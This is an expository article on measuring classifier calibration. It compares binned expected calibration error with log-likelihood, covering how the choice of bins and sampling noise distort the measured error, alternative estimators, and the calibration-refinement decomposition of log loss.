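# Log-likelihood as a substitute for binned calibration error

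## What calibration error and log-likelihood measure

A forecaster who gives probabilities is calibrated if the event occurs in a fraction p of the cases given probability p. The idea comes from weather forecasting, but it also applies to a classifier, a statistical model that takes an input such as an email, a scan or a photograph and returns a probability for each possible label. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a medical example: if a diagnostic system assigns a group of patients a 70% probability of having a disease, about 70% of them should have it. A doctor who weighs the risks of treatment against that 70% relies on the system being calibrated.

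Expected calibration error and log-likelihood are both commonly used to check predicted probabilities. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups and compares the predictions in each group with the observed frequencies. Log-likelihood depends on how much probability the model gave to what happened. It needs no groups, which is a large part of its appeal, but it also depends on how well the model distinguishes cases with different outcomes. Researchers have disagreed for years over whether it can replace calibration error.

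### Calibration and the true frequency

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints an explanation of rain forecasts that used to be on the UK Met Office's website. An 80% chance of rain tomorrow means that over a long run of days with that forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them, so one dry day does not make the forecast wrong. It does not mean that rain will fall over 80% of the region or for 80% of the day.

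Calibration can only be assessed over multiple predictions. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a prediction of 0.7. A single outcome can never match it, because the prediction is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. If the event happens in seven out of ten such cases, the prediction matches the observed frequency exactly.

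Calibration also differs from accuracy. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) describe a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each label. This model is calibrated but useless for telling one case from another. Conversely, a model that always picks the most likely label has the highest possible accuracy, but its calibration can be very poor if it gives that label probability 1 every time.

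Some notation makes this exact. Let X be the information about a case, let Y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, and let f(X) be the model's prediction. The true frequency given the prediction is

$$C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)],$$

which is how often the event occurs among cases that received the same prediction. The model is calibrated when C equals f(X) for every prediction it makes.

C is the probability of the event among cases that receive the same prediction, which is easy to confuse with its probability given everything in X. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with three labels in which six cases all receive the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for two of the cases and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the other four. C averages over all six, which gives (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). A model that separates cases poorly can therefore still be calibrated, provided that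 each prediction matches the label frequencies among the cases that receive it.

The true calibration error is the average distance between f(X) and C over the whole population. Its value depends on which distance is used, so the distance has to be stated. Suppose half of a model's predictions are 0.9 where C is 0.8, and the other half are 0.3 where C is also 0.3. The error is 0.05 with absolute distance and 0.005 with squared distance. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that the absolute version can be read directly as the average amount by which the model's probabilities are wrong.

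### Why C has to be estimated

When forecasters choose from a short list of round numbers, we can find C for a forecast of 30% by counting how many of the days with that forecast were wet. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that an early calibration paper, by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, dealt with this situation. A neural network, however, gives a different number for nearly every case, such as 0.7312 for one and 0.7319 for the next. Only one case then receives exactly 0.7312, so the observed frequency for that prediction is 0 or 1. Berta and colleagues write that C "is never observed and has to be estimated from data".

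Collecting more data alone does not solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber prove this for the squared calibration error. Suppose the predictions can take any value in some interval around a number c. Then, for any method of estimating the error from n cases, the worst-case gap between the method's average estimate and the true error is at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, whether n is a hundred or a million.

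The figure comes from comparing two imaginary populations in which all predictions are very close to 0.5. In the first, every outcome is a fair coin toss, so the model is calibrated and its error is practically zero. In the second, each prediction value determines the outcome, but without any pattern. For example, it always rains when the prediction is 0.50001 and never when it is 0.50002. C is then always 0 or 1, and the squared error is about 0.25. A finite sample in which no prediction is repeated looks the same in both populations, so any method must give about the same answer for both and be off by at least 0.125 for one of them.

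Nobody expects a real classifier to resemble the second population, but ruling that out requires an assumption, usually that C changes only gradually between neighbouring predictions. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives two ways to obtain a guaranteed upper bound on the calibration error. One is to assume that C has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to a limited total. The other is to perturb the classifier's outputs slightly, in a way that forces C to be smooth. When C changes gradually, it can be estimated by grouping neighbouring predictions or by fitting a smooth curve to the outcomes.

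### Binned ECE

Grouping is the older and much the commoner choice. Binned ECE, the form of expected calibration error that most papers report, splits the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, called bins, and puts each prediction into the bin where it falls. Bin m receives $n_m$ of the n cases. Their mean prediction is $\bar{p}_m$, and the frequency with which the event occurred among them is $\bar{y}_m$. Then

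$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|.$$

Each bin contributes the gap between what the model predicted and what happened, weighted by its share of the cases.

For example, Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which fifteen forecasts were between 40% and 49%. It rained after eight of those fifteen, or 53%. If all fifteen are treated as forecasts of 45%, the gap is about 0.083. The bin's weight is 15/123, so it adds about 0.010 to the total calibration error.

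Binned ECE is only an estimate of the true calibration error, and its value depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall. In *Temporal Probability Calibration*, Leathart and Polaczuk (2020) call the number of bins an arbitrary choice.

### Log-likelihood and log loss

The likelihood of a set of outcomes is the probability that the model gave to all of them together. For separate cases this is a product. If a forecaster says 0.8 on three days and rain falls on two of them, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Products of thousands of such numbers become too small to handle, so people take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Log loss is that sum with its sign reversed, divided by the number of cases:

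$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to the label that occurred in case i. Lower log loss is higher log-likelihood. Papers also call it negative log-likelihood, NLL or cross-entropy.

If a model gives an event probability 0.8 and the event happens, the penalty is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, because the model gave that outcome probability 0.2. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of the actual outcome approaches zero, and a single outcome that the model gave probability zero makes the average infinite.

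No bins appear anywhere in this, since each case gets its own cost. It may seem odd that such a score has anything to do with frequencies. The connection shows up in the average. Suppose an event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p. The expected log loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and its slope is

$$L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at p = q. With q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.500 for a report of 0.8, 0.592 for 0.6, 0.545 for 0.9, and 0.929 for 0.99. Exaggerating reduces the loss on most days, but the larger losses on the other days outweigh that reduction.

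With more than two labels, too, predictions have to be compared over a population, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out. On a single case with the first label, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same negative log-likelihood, which looks like a flaw if the third label never occurs. But if the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), the first prediction averages 0.500 and the second 0.639, because one case in five has the second label, and the second prediction gives that label less probability.

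A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Log-likelihood is one well-known example, and the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the other. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. No prediction can score more than 1, so one very bad prediction raises the Brier score far less than it raises the log loss.

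A calibrated forecaster does not score zero on either measure. The forecaster above who correctly reports 0.8 still has an average log loss of 0.500 per day because the weather is uncertain.

### Recalibration, and which probabilities count

A poorly calibrated model can be recalibrated without retraining. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and passes its predictions through a function fitted on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training.

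Many of these methods work on logits, the raw scores that a neural network produces before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5 has logit 0 and 0.9 has logit 2.197. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. A temperature of 2 turns a prediction of 0.9 into 0.75 and one of 0.99 into about 0.91, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Temperatures below 1 push predictions towards 0 or 1. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels within a case, so the model's top choice and accuracy stay the same.

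Isotonic regression adjusts predictions with a step function that never decreases, fitted to minimize squared error on the held-out outcomes. It is more flexible than a simple S-shaped correction because it can correct any distortion that keeps predictions in the right order, but it can also fit noise. According to *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, it does at least as well as the S-shaped correction once there are more than about 1,000 cases.

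With many labels, calibration can be measured for the predicted label alone or for other labels too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, examined the first kind, called top-label calibration. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the probabilities given to the other labels can be anything. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, object that a physician may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease. The choice also affects comparisons with log loss, which depends on the probability given to the label that occurred. When the model's top choice is wrong, top-label calibration ignores that probability.

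### The disagreement over log loss

Guo and colleagues used binned ECE as their main measure, but they also wrote that log loss "can be used to indirectly measure model calibration". This is partly justified because expected log loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the true probabilities. Late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, they also saw its test error fall from 29% to 27% while its test log loss got worse. They took this to mean that the network was gaining accuracy in exchange for worse probabilities. When they chose a temperature for another 110-layer network using only log loss, its binned ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

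Many papers go further and omit "indirectly". *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2019) describes log loss as the common way to measure a model's level of calibration. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026), a paper on detecting faults from computer logs, states that "Lower NLL indicates better calibrated confidence estimates". A few lines later, it describes the Brier score as reflecting both calibration and the ability to separate classes, which is equally true of log loss. Lane's review lists log loss among its 82 calibration metrics and states that a small value means a well-calibrated model, but adds that log loss conflates accuracy with calibration.

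Nixon and colleagues, by contrast, argued that proper scoring rules such as log loss do not directly measure calibration. Researchers already train models to minimise these rules, they noted, yet the models are often miscalibrated, so calibration needs to be measured separately. *RCProb* (2026), on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, also separates log loss from calibration error, reporting log loss under the heading of probabilistic quality. It includes log loss because a model can have a small calibration error even when its probabilities are uninformative.

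Leathart and Polaczuk write that neither log loss nor the Brier score strictly measures calibration, because both compare a prediction with a single label rather than with the true probabilities. They still consider both to be "good proxy metrics".

Even cautious sources disagree on whether log loss can be used to compare the calibration of two models. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) states that log loss mixes calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell classes apart, and therefore suits only "relative assessment of calibration". On that view, its absolute value means little, but comparing two models by it is legitimate. The scikit-learn guide, however, warns that a model with a lower Brier score may be the worse calibrated of the two if it is much better at telling cases apart, and it treats log loss as combining the same two properties.

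## How the choice of bins changes the measured error

The main appeal of binned ECE over log loss is that it doesn't directly reward a model for telling cases apart. But it requires a choice of bins, and that choice can change which of two models has the lower measured error, even when the predictions and outcomes stay the same.

Suppose there are 200 cases in two groups of 100. The event occurs 15 times in group P and 25 times in group Q. Model M predicts 0.25 for everyone in P and 0.15 for everyone in Q, so it ranks the groups in the wrong order. Model N predicts 0.11 for P and 0.21 for Q, so it ranks them correctly, but both predictions are 0.04 too low.

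With bins of width 0.1, each group falls in its own bin. M is off by 0.10 in both bins and N by 0.04, so their binned ECEs are 0.10 and 0.04. If all the predictions go into one wide bin instead, M's binned ECE is 0, because its mean prediction is 0.20 and the event occurs in 40 of the 200 cases. N's mean prediction is 0.16, so its binned ECE is still 0.04. With the wide bin, M therefore appears perfectly calibrated and better than N.

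If the frequencies of 15% and 25% also hold in the population, the true calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.04, and the narrow bins gave the right answer. (Log loss also favours N, at 0.499 against 0.524.)

The ranking can also reverse with less extreme choices than a single bin. Four bins of width 0.25 have an edge exactly at M's prediction of 0.25. If the software assigns edge values to the lower bin, M's two predictions share a bin and M's error is 0. If it assigns them to the upper bin, M's error is 0.10. N's error is 0.04 either way, so the ranking depends on how the software handles edge values, which papers rarely mention.

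### Errors that cancel inside a bin

In the wide bin, M's predictions are 0.10 too high for half the cases and 0.10 too low for the other half, so the errors cancel. N's errors have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that over a whole population, binning can hide error but never add it. The argument for one bin is short. The gap between the mean prediction and the frequency of the event is the average of f(X) − C over the bin, and the size of an average is at most the average of the sizes:

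$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)-C \mid \text{bin}]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(X)-C|\; \big|\; \text{bin}\,\bigr].$$

The binned error is at most the true calibration error. Within each bin, the absolute value of the average gap between predicted probability and outcome frequency is at most the average absolute gap, and the inequality still holds after averaging over bins, weighted by their share of the cases. Jensen's inequality, which generalizes this to any convex function, gives the same result for squared distance.

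By the same reasoning, splitting a bin in two can only raise the measured error or leave it unchanged. Using more bins guarantees this only when each new bin lies inside an old one. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits every bin in two, but going from 10 to 15 moves most of the edges, so the measured error can fall.

In an example from Nixon and colleagues, a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It gives its top choice a probability of 0.52 in 450 cases, all of them wrong, and 0.58 in the other 550, all of them right. With ten equal-width bins, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean prediction is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the binned ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the two groups, and the binned ECE rises to 0.465.

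Any fixed set of bins can hide a large calibration error. For any bins chosen in advance, and a model whose outputs vary continuously, Kumar and colleagues construct a population with a binned error of exactly 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. All predictions lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens when the prediction is below a certain point and never when it is above, and that point is chosen so that the event's frequency in the bin equals the mean prediction. For example, if the predictions in a bin are spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51, the event happens whenever the prediction is below 0.50. The frequency and the mean prediction are then both 0.50, but C is 1 or 0 at every prediction. Splitting the bin at 0.50 would reveal the error, but another population could be constructed in the same way for the new bins.

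### Noise in small bins

These proofs suggest using as many bins as possible when the error is measured on the whole population. With a finite sample, very small bins create an error of their own, because the observed frequency in a bin differs from the true one by chance. The formula takes the absolute value, so a chance difference in either direction makes a positive contribution.

Take a calibrated model that makes n = 1,000 predictions, all close to 0.5, and sort them into M bins with equal numbers of cases. Each bin holds k = n/M cases. The number of events in a bin follows a binomial distribution, so the observed frequency has standard deviation

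$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{k}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For a roughly normal quantity, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. The expected binned ECE is therefore about

$$0.80\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{k}} \approx 0.40\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}.$$

If a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, all near 0.5, its true calibration error is zero, but its expected measured error depends on the number of bins. With 10 bins of 100 cases, the expected measured error is 0.04. With 100 bins of 10 cases, the exact binomial calculation gives 0.12. With 1,000 bins of one case each, the gap between prediction and outcome is about 0.5 in every bin whatever the outcomes are, so the measure gives no information about calibration.

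The noise doubles with four times as many bins and halves with four times as many cases. With 10 bins, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 16,000 cases. The noise is smaller for predictions near 0 or 1, because the outcomes vary less. At 0.95, ten bins of 100 cases give about 0.017 instead of 0.04. In the example of groups P and Q, a calibrated model that predicted 0.15 and 0.25 would still have an average binned ECE of about 0.03 on samples of 200 cases, so N's 0.04 would be weak evidence of miscalibration if we had only that one sample.

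Noise distorts small errors much more than large ones. With the same ten bins of 100 cases and a model that is off by the same amount everywhere, a true error of 0.10 gives an average binned ECE of about 0.101, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a gap that large. A true error of 0.02 gives about 0.043, compared with 0.040 for the calibrated model. Binned ECE therefore works worst for comparing two nearly calibrated models, a common situation after recalibration.

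More data does not help if the analyst also keeps adding bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, worked out what happens to the squared version when the bins become ever narrower but each still holds ν cases. If r(s) is the true frequency at prediction s, the expected error approaches

$$\int_0^1 \left[(r(s)-s)^2 + \frac{r(s)\,(1-r(s))}{\nu}\right] ds.$$

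The first term is the squared calibration error and the second is noise, called the noise floor. For a calibrated model with 16 cases per bin (ν = 16), the first term is zero and the second is 1/96, or about 0.010, however large the sample. Bins are weighted by width rather than by number of cases, which makes no difference if predictions are spread evenly. In simulations with 16 cases per bin and samples of up to about a million, calibrated and miscalibrated data gave very similar errors. The measured error approaches the true value only if the bins become narrower while the number of cases in each one grows.

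### Predictions that are almost equal

The true calibration error has a further problem, which would remain even if we knew the whole population. If the entire population is two cases, one labelled 0 and one labelled 1, and a model predicts 0.5 for both, then the event occurs in half the cases with that prediction, so C = 0.5 and the error is 0.

If we now lower the prediction for the case labelled 0 to 0.5 − ε and raise the other to 0.5 + ε, each case has its own prediction. C is then 0 for the first case and 1 for the second, so the error is 0.5 − ε. With ε = 0.001, the predictions are 0.499 and 0.501, and the error rises from 0 to 0.499, although hardly anyone would act differently on the two sets of predictions.

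Whether binned ECE jumps too depends on the bin edges. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the predictions 0.499 and 0.501, so the ECE is 0.499. With fifteen equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0. Log loss barely changes when the predictions move from 0.5 to these values, going from 0.693 to 0.691.

### Experiments that changed only the bins

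The examples so far are artificial. Several groups have tested how much the bins matter for real classifiers by changing the binning while keeping the predictions and outcomes fixed.

Kumar and colleagues tested VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 20,000 of 50,000 validation images to recalibrate the model by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the predictions. They used another 5,000 to set the edges of equal-count bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the top-label error. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02. It rose with more bins, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. The error on ImageNet also rose with more bins when they used absolute gaps, with both equal-count and equal-width bins.

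Hidden error would produce this pattern, but noise also raises the measured error. The 0.02 is the square root of the average squared gap, which is therefore 0.0004. With 100 bins, each would hold 250 of the 25,000 images, and chance could add up to 0.001 to the squared error of an uncorrected estimate. The 90% intervals, computed by resampling the data 1,000 times, show how much the estimate varies between samples, but they do not remove an upward bias. The rise is evidence of hidden error only to the extent that it exceeds what noise would add.

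On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the squared version again rose with the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues called their results with absolute gaps inconclusive because the error bars were large. They had only 8,000 test images, and the model was right 93.1% of the time, so there was little error to measure.

Nixon and colleagues tested whether the choice of bins changes the ranking of recalibration methods, which matters to someone choosing between them. They applied several methods to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked them by calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-count bins. The rankings were more stable with equal-count bins, but they still changed a good deal.

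They also ranked eight methods under 32 variants of calibration error. Two of these variants measure error on the top label with absolute gaps and differ only in the type of bin. Temperature scaling came first and isotonic regression fifth with equal-width bins, but with equal-count bins isotonic regression came second and temperature scaling fifth. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, came last both times. A paper that compared only temperature scaling and isotonic regression could therefore have found either one better, depending on the type of bin.

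This comparison can show that the measures disagree, but not which of them is right, because nobody knew the true error of any of the eight methods. A stable ranking could also be consistently wrong. Nixon and colleagues list the lack of a known true value as a basic difficulty in comparing calibration measures.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulated data with a known calibration error. They started with the outputs of ten image classifiers, which covered four network designs and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its top-label probabilities and another to the relation between probability and accuracy. These two curves determine the true calibration error. The researchers then drew 1,000 artificial datasets from each pair of curves, estimated the error on each dataset, and compared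 the average estimate with the true value.

Binned ECE was too high in some settings and too low in others. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size, as expected from the two opposing effects. With the usual 15 bins, equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. This is because these classifiers are mostly very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases into the top bin and leave the others nearly empty.

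The bias was greatest for calibrated models. With 5,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could appear to have an error of about 2%. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's probabilities were distributed. Roelofs and colleagues also estimated that detecting miscalibration takes more than 10,000 cases when the true error is 2%, and that with fewer than 500 cases, miscalibration can be detected only if the true error exceeds 10%.

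The true error in this experiment is exact for the simulated data, but that data is only as realistic as the fitted curves. For most classifiers, binned ECE was fairly close on simulated and real data. The largest difference was for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, with 19.7% on simulated data and 23.1% on real data.

Some studies find binning harmless largely because their samples are large. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measured the calibration error of a ResNet18 classifier on the ImageNet training images, using absolute gaps. For the 1,300 images of night snakes, the error ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.4 as they varied the number of bins. It changed by similarly large amounts for sidewinders, huskies, wild boars and sunglasses. For all 1.28 million images together, the error stayed fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024.

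*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also reports that the number of bins has little effect. Segmentation models label every pixel, so even a modest test set contains many predictions. Using 20, 30, 40 or 50 bins changed the error only slightly for most methods and left their ranking the same. A second measure, which gives every non-empty bin equal weight, changed more in absolute terms because bins with few predictions count as much as full ones. The standard measure may be less stable with fewer than 20 bins, which the paper did not test.

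Binning raises a different problem when language models state their confidence in words or numbers. The models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) report confidence from 0 to 100 and mostly choose a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so small changes in the bin edges move large blocks of answers. For example, answers at 95 and 100 share a bin when there are 10 bins, but are separate when there are 20 bins that include their upper edges. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. If enough answers share each stated value, the analyst can group them by value instead of using intervals.

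### Reducing the dependence on bins

Equal-count bins are the simplest improvement, and Nixon et al. and Roelofs et al. both recommend them. They avoid nearly empty bins, but the analyst still has to choose how many to use. Equal-count bins can also become very wide where predictions are sparse, a limitation Nixon et al. acknowledge, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin.

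Debiasing subtracts the part of the error that noise is expected to add. Kumar and colleagues studied a version from meteorology for squared gaps. If a bin has $n_m$ cases, mean prediction $\bar p_m$ and observed frequency $\bar y_m$, its contribution before weighting is

$$(\bar y_m-\bar p_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}.$$

For the calibrated model with 1,000 predictions near 0.5, the first term averages 0.0025 with 10 bins and 0.025 with 100. Subtracting the second term, which has the same average, gives an expected result of zero in both cases. "Verified Uncertainty Calibration" proves that the number of cases sufficient for an accurate debiased estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number sufficient for the uncorrected estimate grows with the number of bins. The paper also tested both estimates on CIFAR-10 by drawing repeated samples from 7,000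 images and comparing each estimate with the value on all 7,000. The debiased estimates were closer, especially with many bins or few cases.

The correction removes noise but can't recover errors that cancelled within a bin. For M in one wide bin, it gives a squared error of −0.0008, although the true value is 0.01. The analyst also has to choose the bins, as before. For absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offered only a heuristic correction and could not prove that it works.

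They also proposed changing the model instead of the measurement. Their method first fits a smooth recalibration curve, then replaces the predictions in each bin with their average, so the model returns only a limited set of values. Many cases then share each value, which makes C easy to estimate. With 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, this gave 35% lower error than histogram binning, an older method that replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. The number of values is still a choice, and the result applies to the altered model, not the original.

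Other methods choose the number of bins from the data. Roelofs and colleagues start with two equal-count bins and add more until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next. They then use the last number of bins before the fall. The rule assumes that higher predictions go with higher true frequencies, so any fall must be noise. Across their simulations, the average size of the bias was 0.35 percentage points with this rule, against 0.50 for the debiased estimate. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the rule for all its calibration measurements.

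The simulations may make the rule look better than it is, because every fitted curve was increasing, as the rule assumes. For perfectly calibrated models, the best number of bins was four or fewer, the rule chose too many, and debiasing did better. The researchers also picked the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. Standard binned ECE matched their reference choice for three classifiers, and the new rule matched it for seven. The reference choices also came from fitted curves, because the true errors of these real classifiers are unknown.

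*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) chooses the number of bins by cross-validation. It treats binned ECE as a form of recalibration. If all the predictions in each bin are shifted by the same amount so that their mean equals the observed frequency, the average size of the shifts is the binned ECE. Too many bins therefore overfit the test data, and too few are too rigid to follow the true calibration curve. Cross-validation fits the shifts on one part of the test data and keeps the number of bins that best predicts the outcomes in the rest. The analyst still has to choose between equal-width and equal-count bins. This view also allows any other recalibration curve in place of bins. In the paper's experiments, isotonic regression and S-shaped curves were usually closer to the true calibration curve than binned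 averages.

Kernel smoothing uses weights instead of bins with hard edges. To estimate C at 0.7, it averages the outcomes of all nearby cases, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The analyst must choose how far "nearby" extends (the bandwidth), which involves the same compromise as choosing a bin width. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the least bias of any estimator for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. They blamed its bandwidth rule, which its designers had tested on data of a quite different shape. Berta and colleagues also compared 17 estimators on data with known error. They mention a newer method that sets the bandwidth automatically, but its result is a smoothed quantity, not the true calibration error.

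Smooth calibration error is the largest average of w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) over all functions w whose values and slopes stay between −1 and 1. Computing it does not require estimating C. If a model's errors follow a broad pattern, some w will match it and give a large average. Because w changes slowly, predictions that are almost equal get almost the same weight. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth error is about 0.0005, so the jump disappears.

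Limiting the slope of w lets errors at neighbouring predictions cancel again. For N, choosing w = 1 everywhere gives 0.04, the same as its true calibration error. For M, w should be high at 0.15 and low at 0.25, but it can differ by at most 0.1 between them, so the smooth error is only 0.005. The smooth error therefore ranks M ahead of N, as the single wide bin did, even though it uses no bins. Choosing the slope limit means choosing how far apart two predictions must be before opposite errors count in full.

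Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by prediction, multiply each case's error y − f(x) by the next case's error, and average the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same C, so where the model is off, their errors tend to have the same sign and a positive product. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to zero. For the 1,000 calibrated predictions near 0.5, every product is about 0.25 or −0.25, and their average has a standard deviation of about 0.008.

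The method estimates the squared calibration error and has nothing to tune. The estimate's expected value is never above the true error and falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total of all the rises and falls in C − f(X) across the range of predictions. The analyst has to assume that V is moderate. The guarantee for a single sample is also loose. With 1,000 cases, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.10 of its expected value with 95% probability, and that margin is about ten times M's squared error of 0.01.

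Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative differences instead. They too sort the cases by prediction, but then add up the errors one by one:

$$C_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_i-p_i).$$

(These $C_k$ are running totals, unrelated to the true frequency C.) If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If the predictions are too low over some range, it rises steadily there. Two statistics summarise the curve, its greatest distance from zero and the difference between its highest and lowest points. For a calibrated model, both shrink as the sample grows. With 1,000 predictions near 0.5, the greatest distance averages about 0.02. For the night snake images, it was 0.081, which is 6.6 times the standard deviation of the final total under a calibrated model. This is strong evidence of miscalibration, from the same 1,300 images for which binned ECE could take almost any value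 between 0.1 and 0.4.

There are no bins or bandwidth to choose, only which of the two summaries to use. Neither summary is the average distance between predictions and true frequencies. In the P and Q example, the running total's greatest distance from zero is 0.05 for M and 0.04 for N. This ranks the models correctly but makes them look much closer than they are. Long runs of errors in one direction dominate the result. If M's predictions alternated between 0.10 too high and 0.10 too low over twenty equally large groups instead of two, its true calibration error would still be 0.10, but apart from noise the running total would never move more than 0.005 from zero.

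## Proofs about comparing two models by log-likelihood

Computing log loss requires no bins and no estimate of C, the true frequency given the prediction, but log loss depends on both calibration and how well a model separates cases. An exact formula splits expected log loss into a calibration part and a separation part. We can use this formula to prove when the model with the lower log loss is also better calibrated, and to construct cases where it isn't.

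### The calibration–refinement identity

Take all the cases that receive the same prediction p, and let c be the fraction of them in which the event occurs. A fraction c of these cases cost −ln p each and the rest cost −ln(1 − p) each, so their average log loss is

$$-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p).$$

If the model had predicted c for these cases, the average would have been

$$H(c)=-c\ln c-(1-c)\ln(1-c).$$

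This is the entropy of c. It is the lowest average that any single prediction can reach for this group, because expected log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Subtracting it from the actual average leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence from c to p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)=c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}.$$

The divergence is zero when p equals c and positive otherwise. It is the expected increase in log loss from predicting p when the correct probability is c.

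The average log loss in each group is therefore KL(c‖p) + H(c). Averaging over the groups in proportion to their size gives the identity for the whole population:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\bigr]}_{\text{KL calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

H(C) peaks at 0.693 when C = 0.5 and falls to zero at C = 0 and C = 1. Refinement error is therefore low when cases that share a prediction nearly always have the same outcome. It depends only on which cases share a prediction, not on the value of that prediction.

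The same steps work for more than two labels. The prediction and c become lists of probabilities, and the sums run over all the labels. Two cases then share a prediction only if their predicted probabilities match for every label.

Meteorologists found the first versions of this identity. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divides the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits a two-part version to Sanders in 1963. DeGroot and Fienberg's *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983) proves that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and lists the logarithmic rule as an example. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008, published in a journal in 2009) extends the result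 to any finite number of labels. Bröcker came across DeGroot and Fienberg's theorem only while preparing the manuscript, and remarks that few atmospheric scientists seemed to know it.

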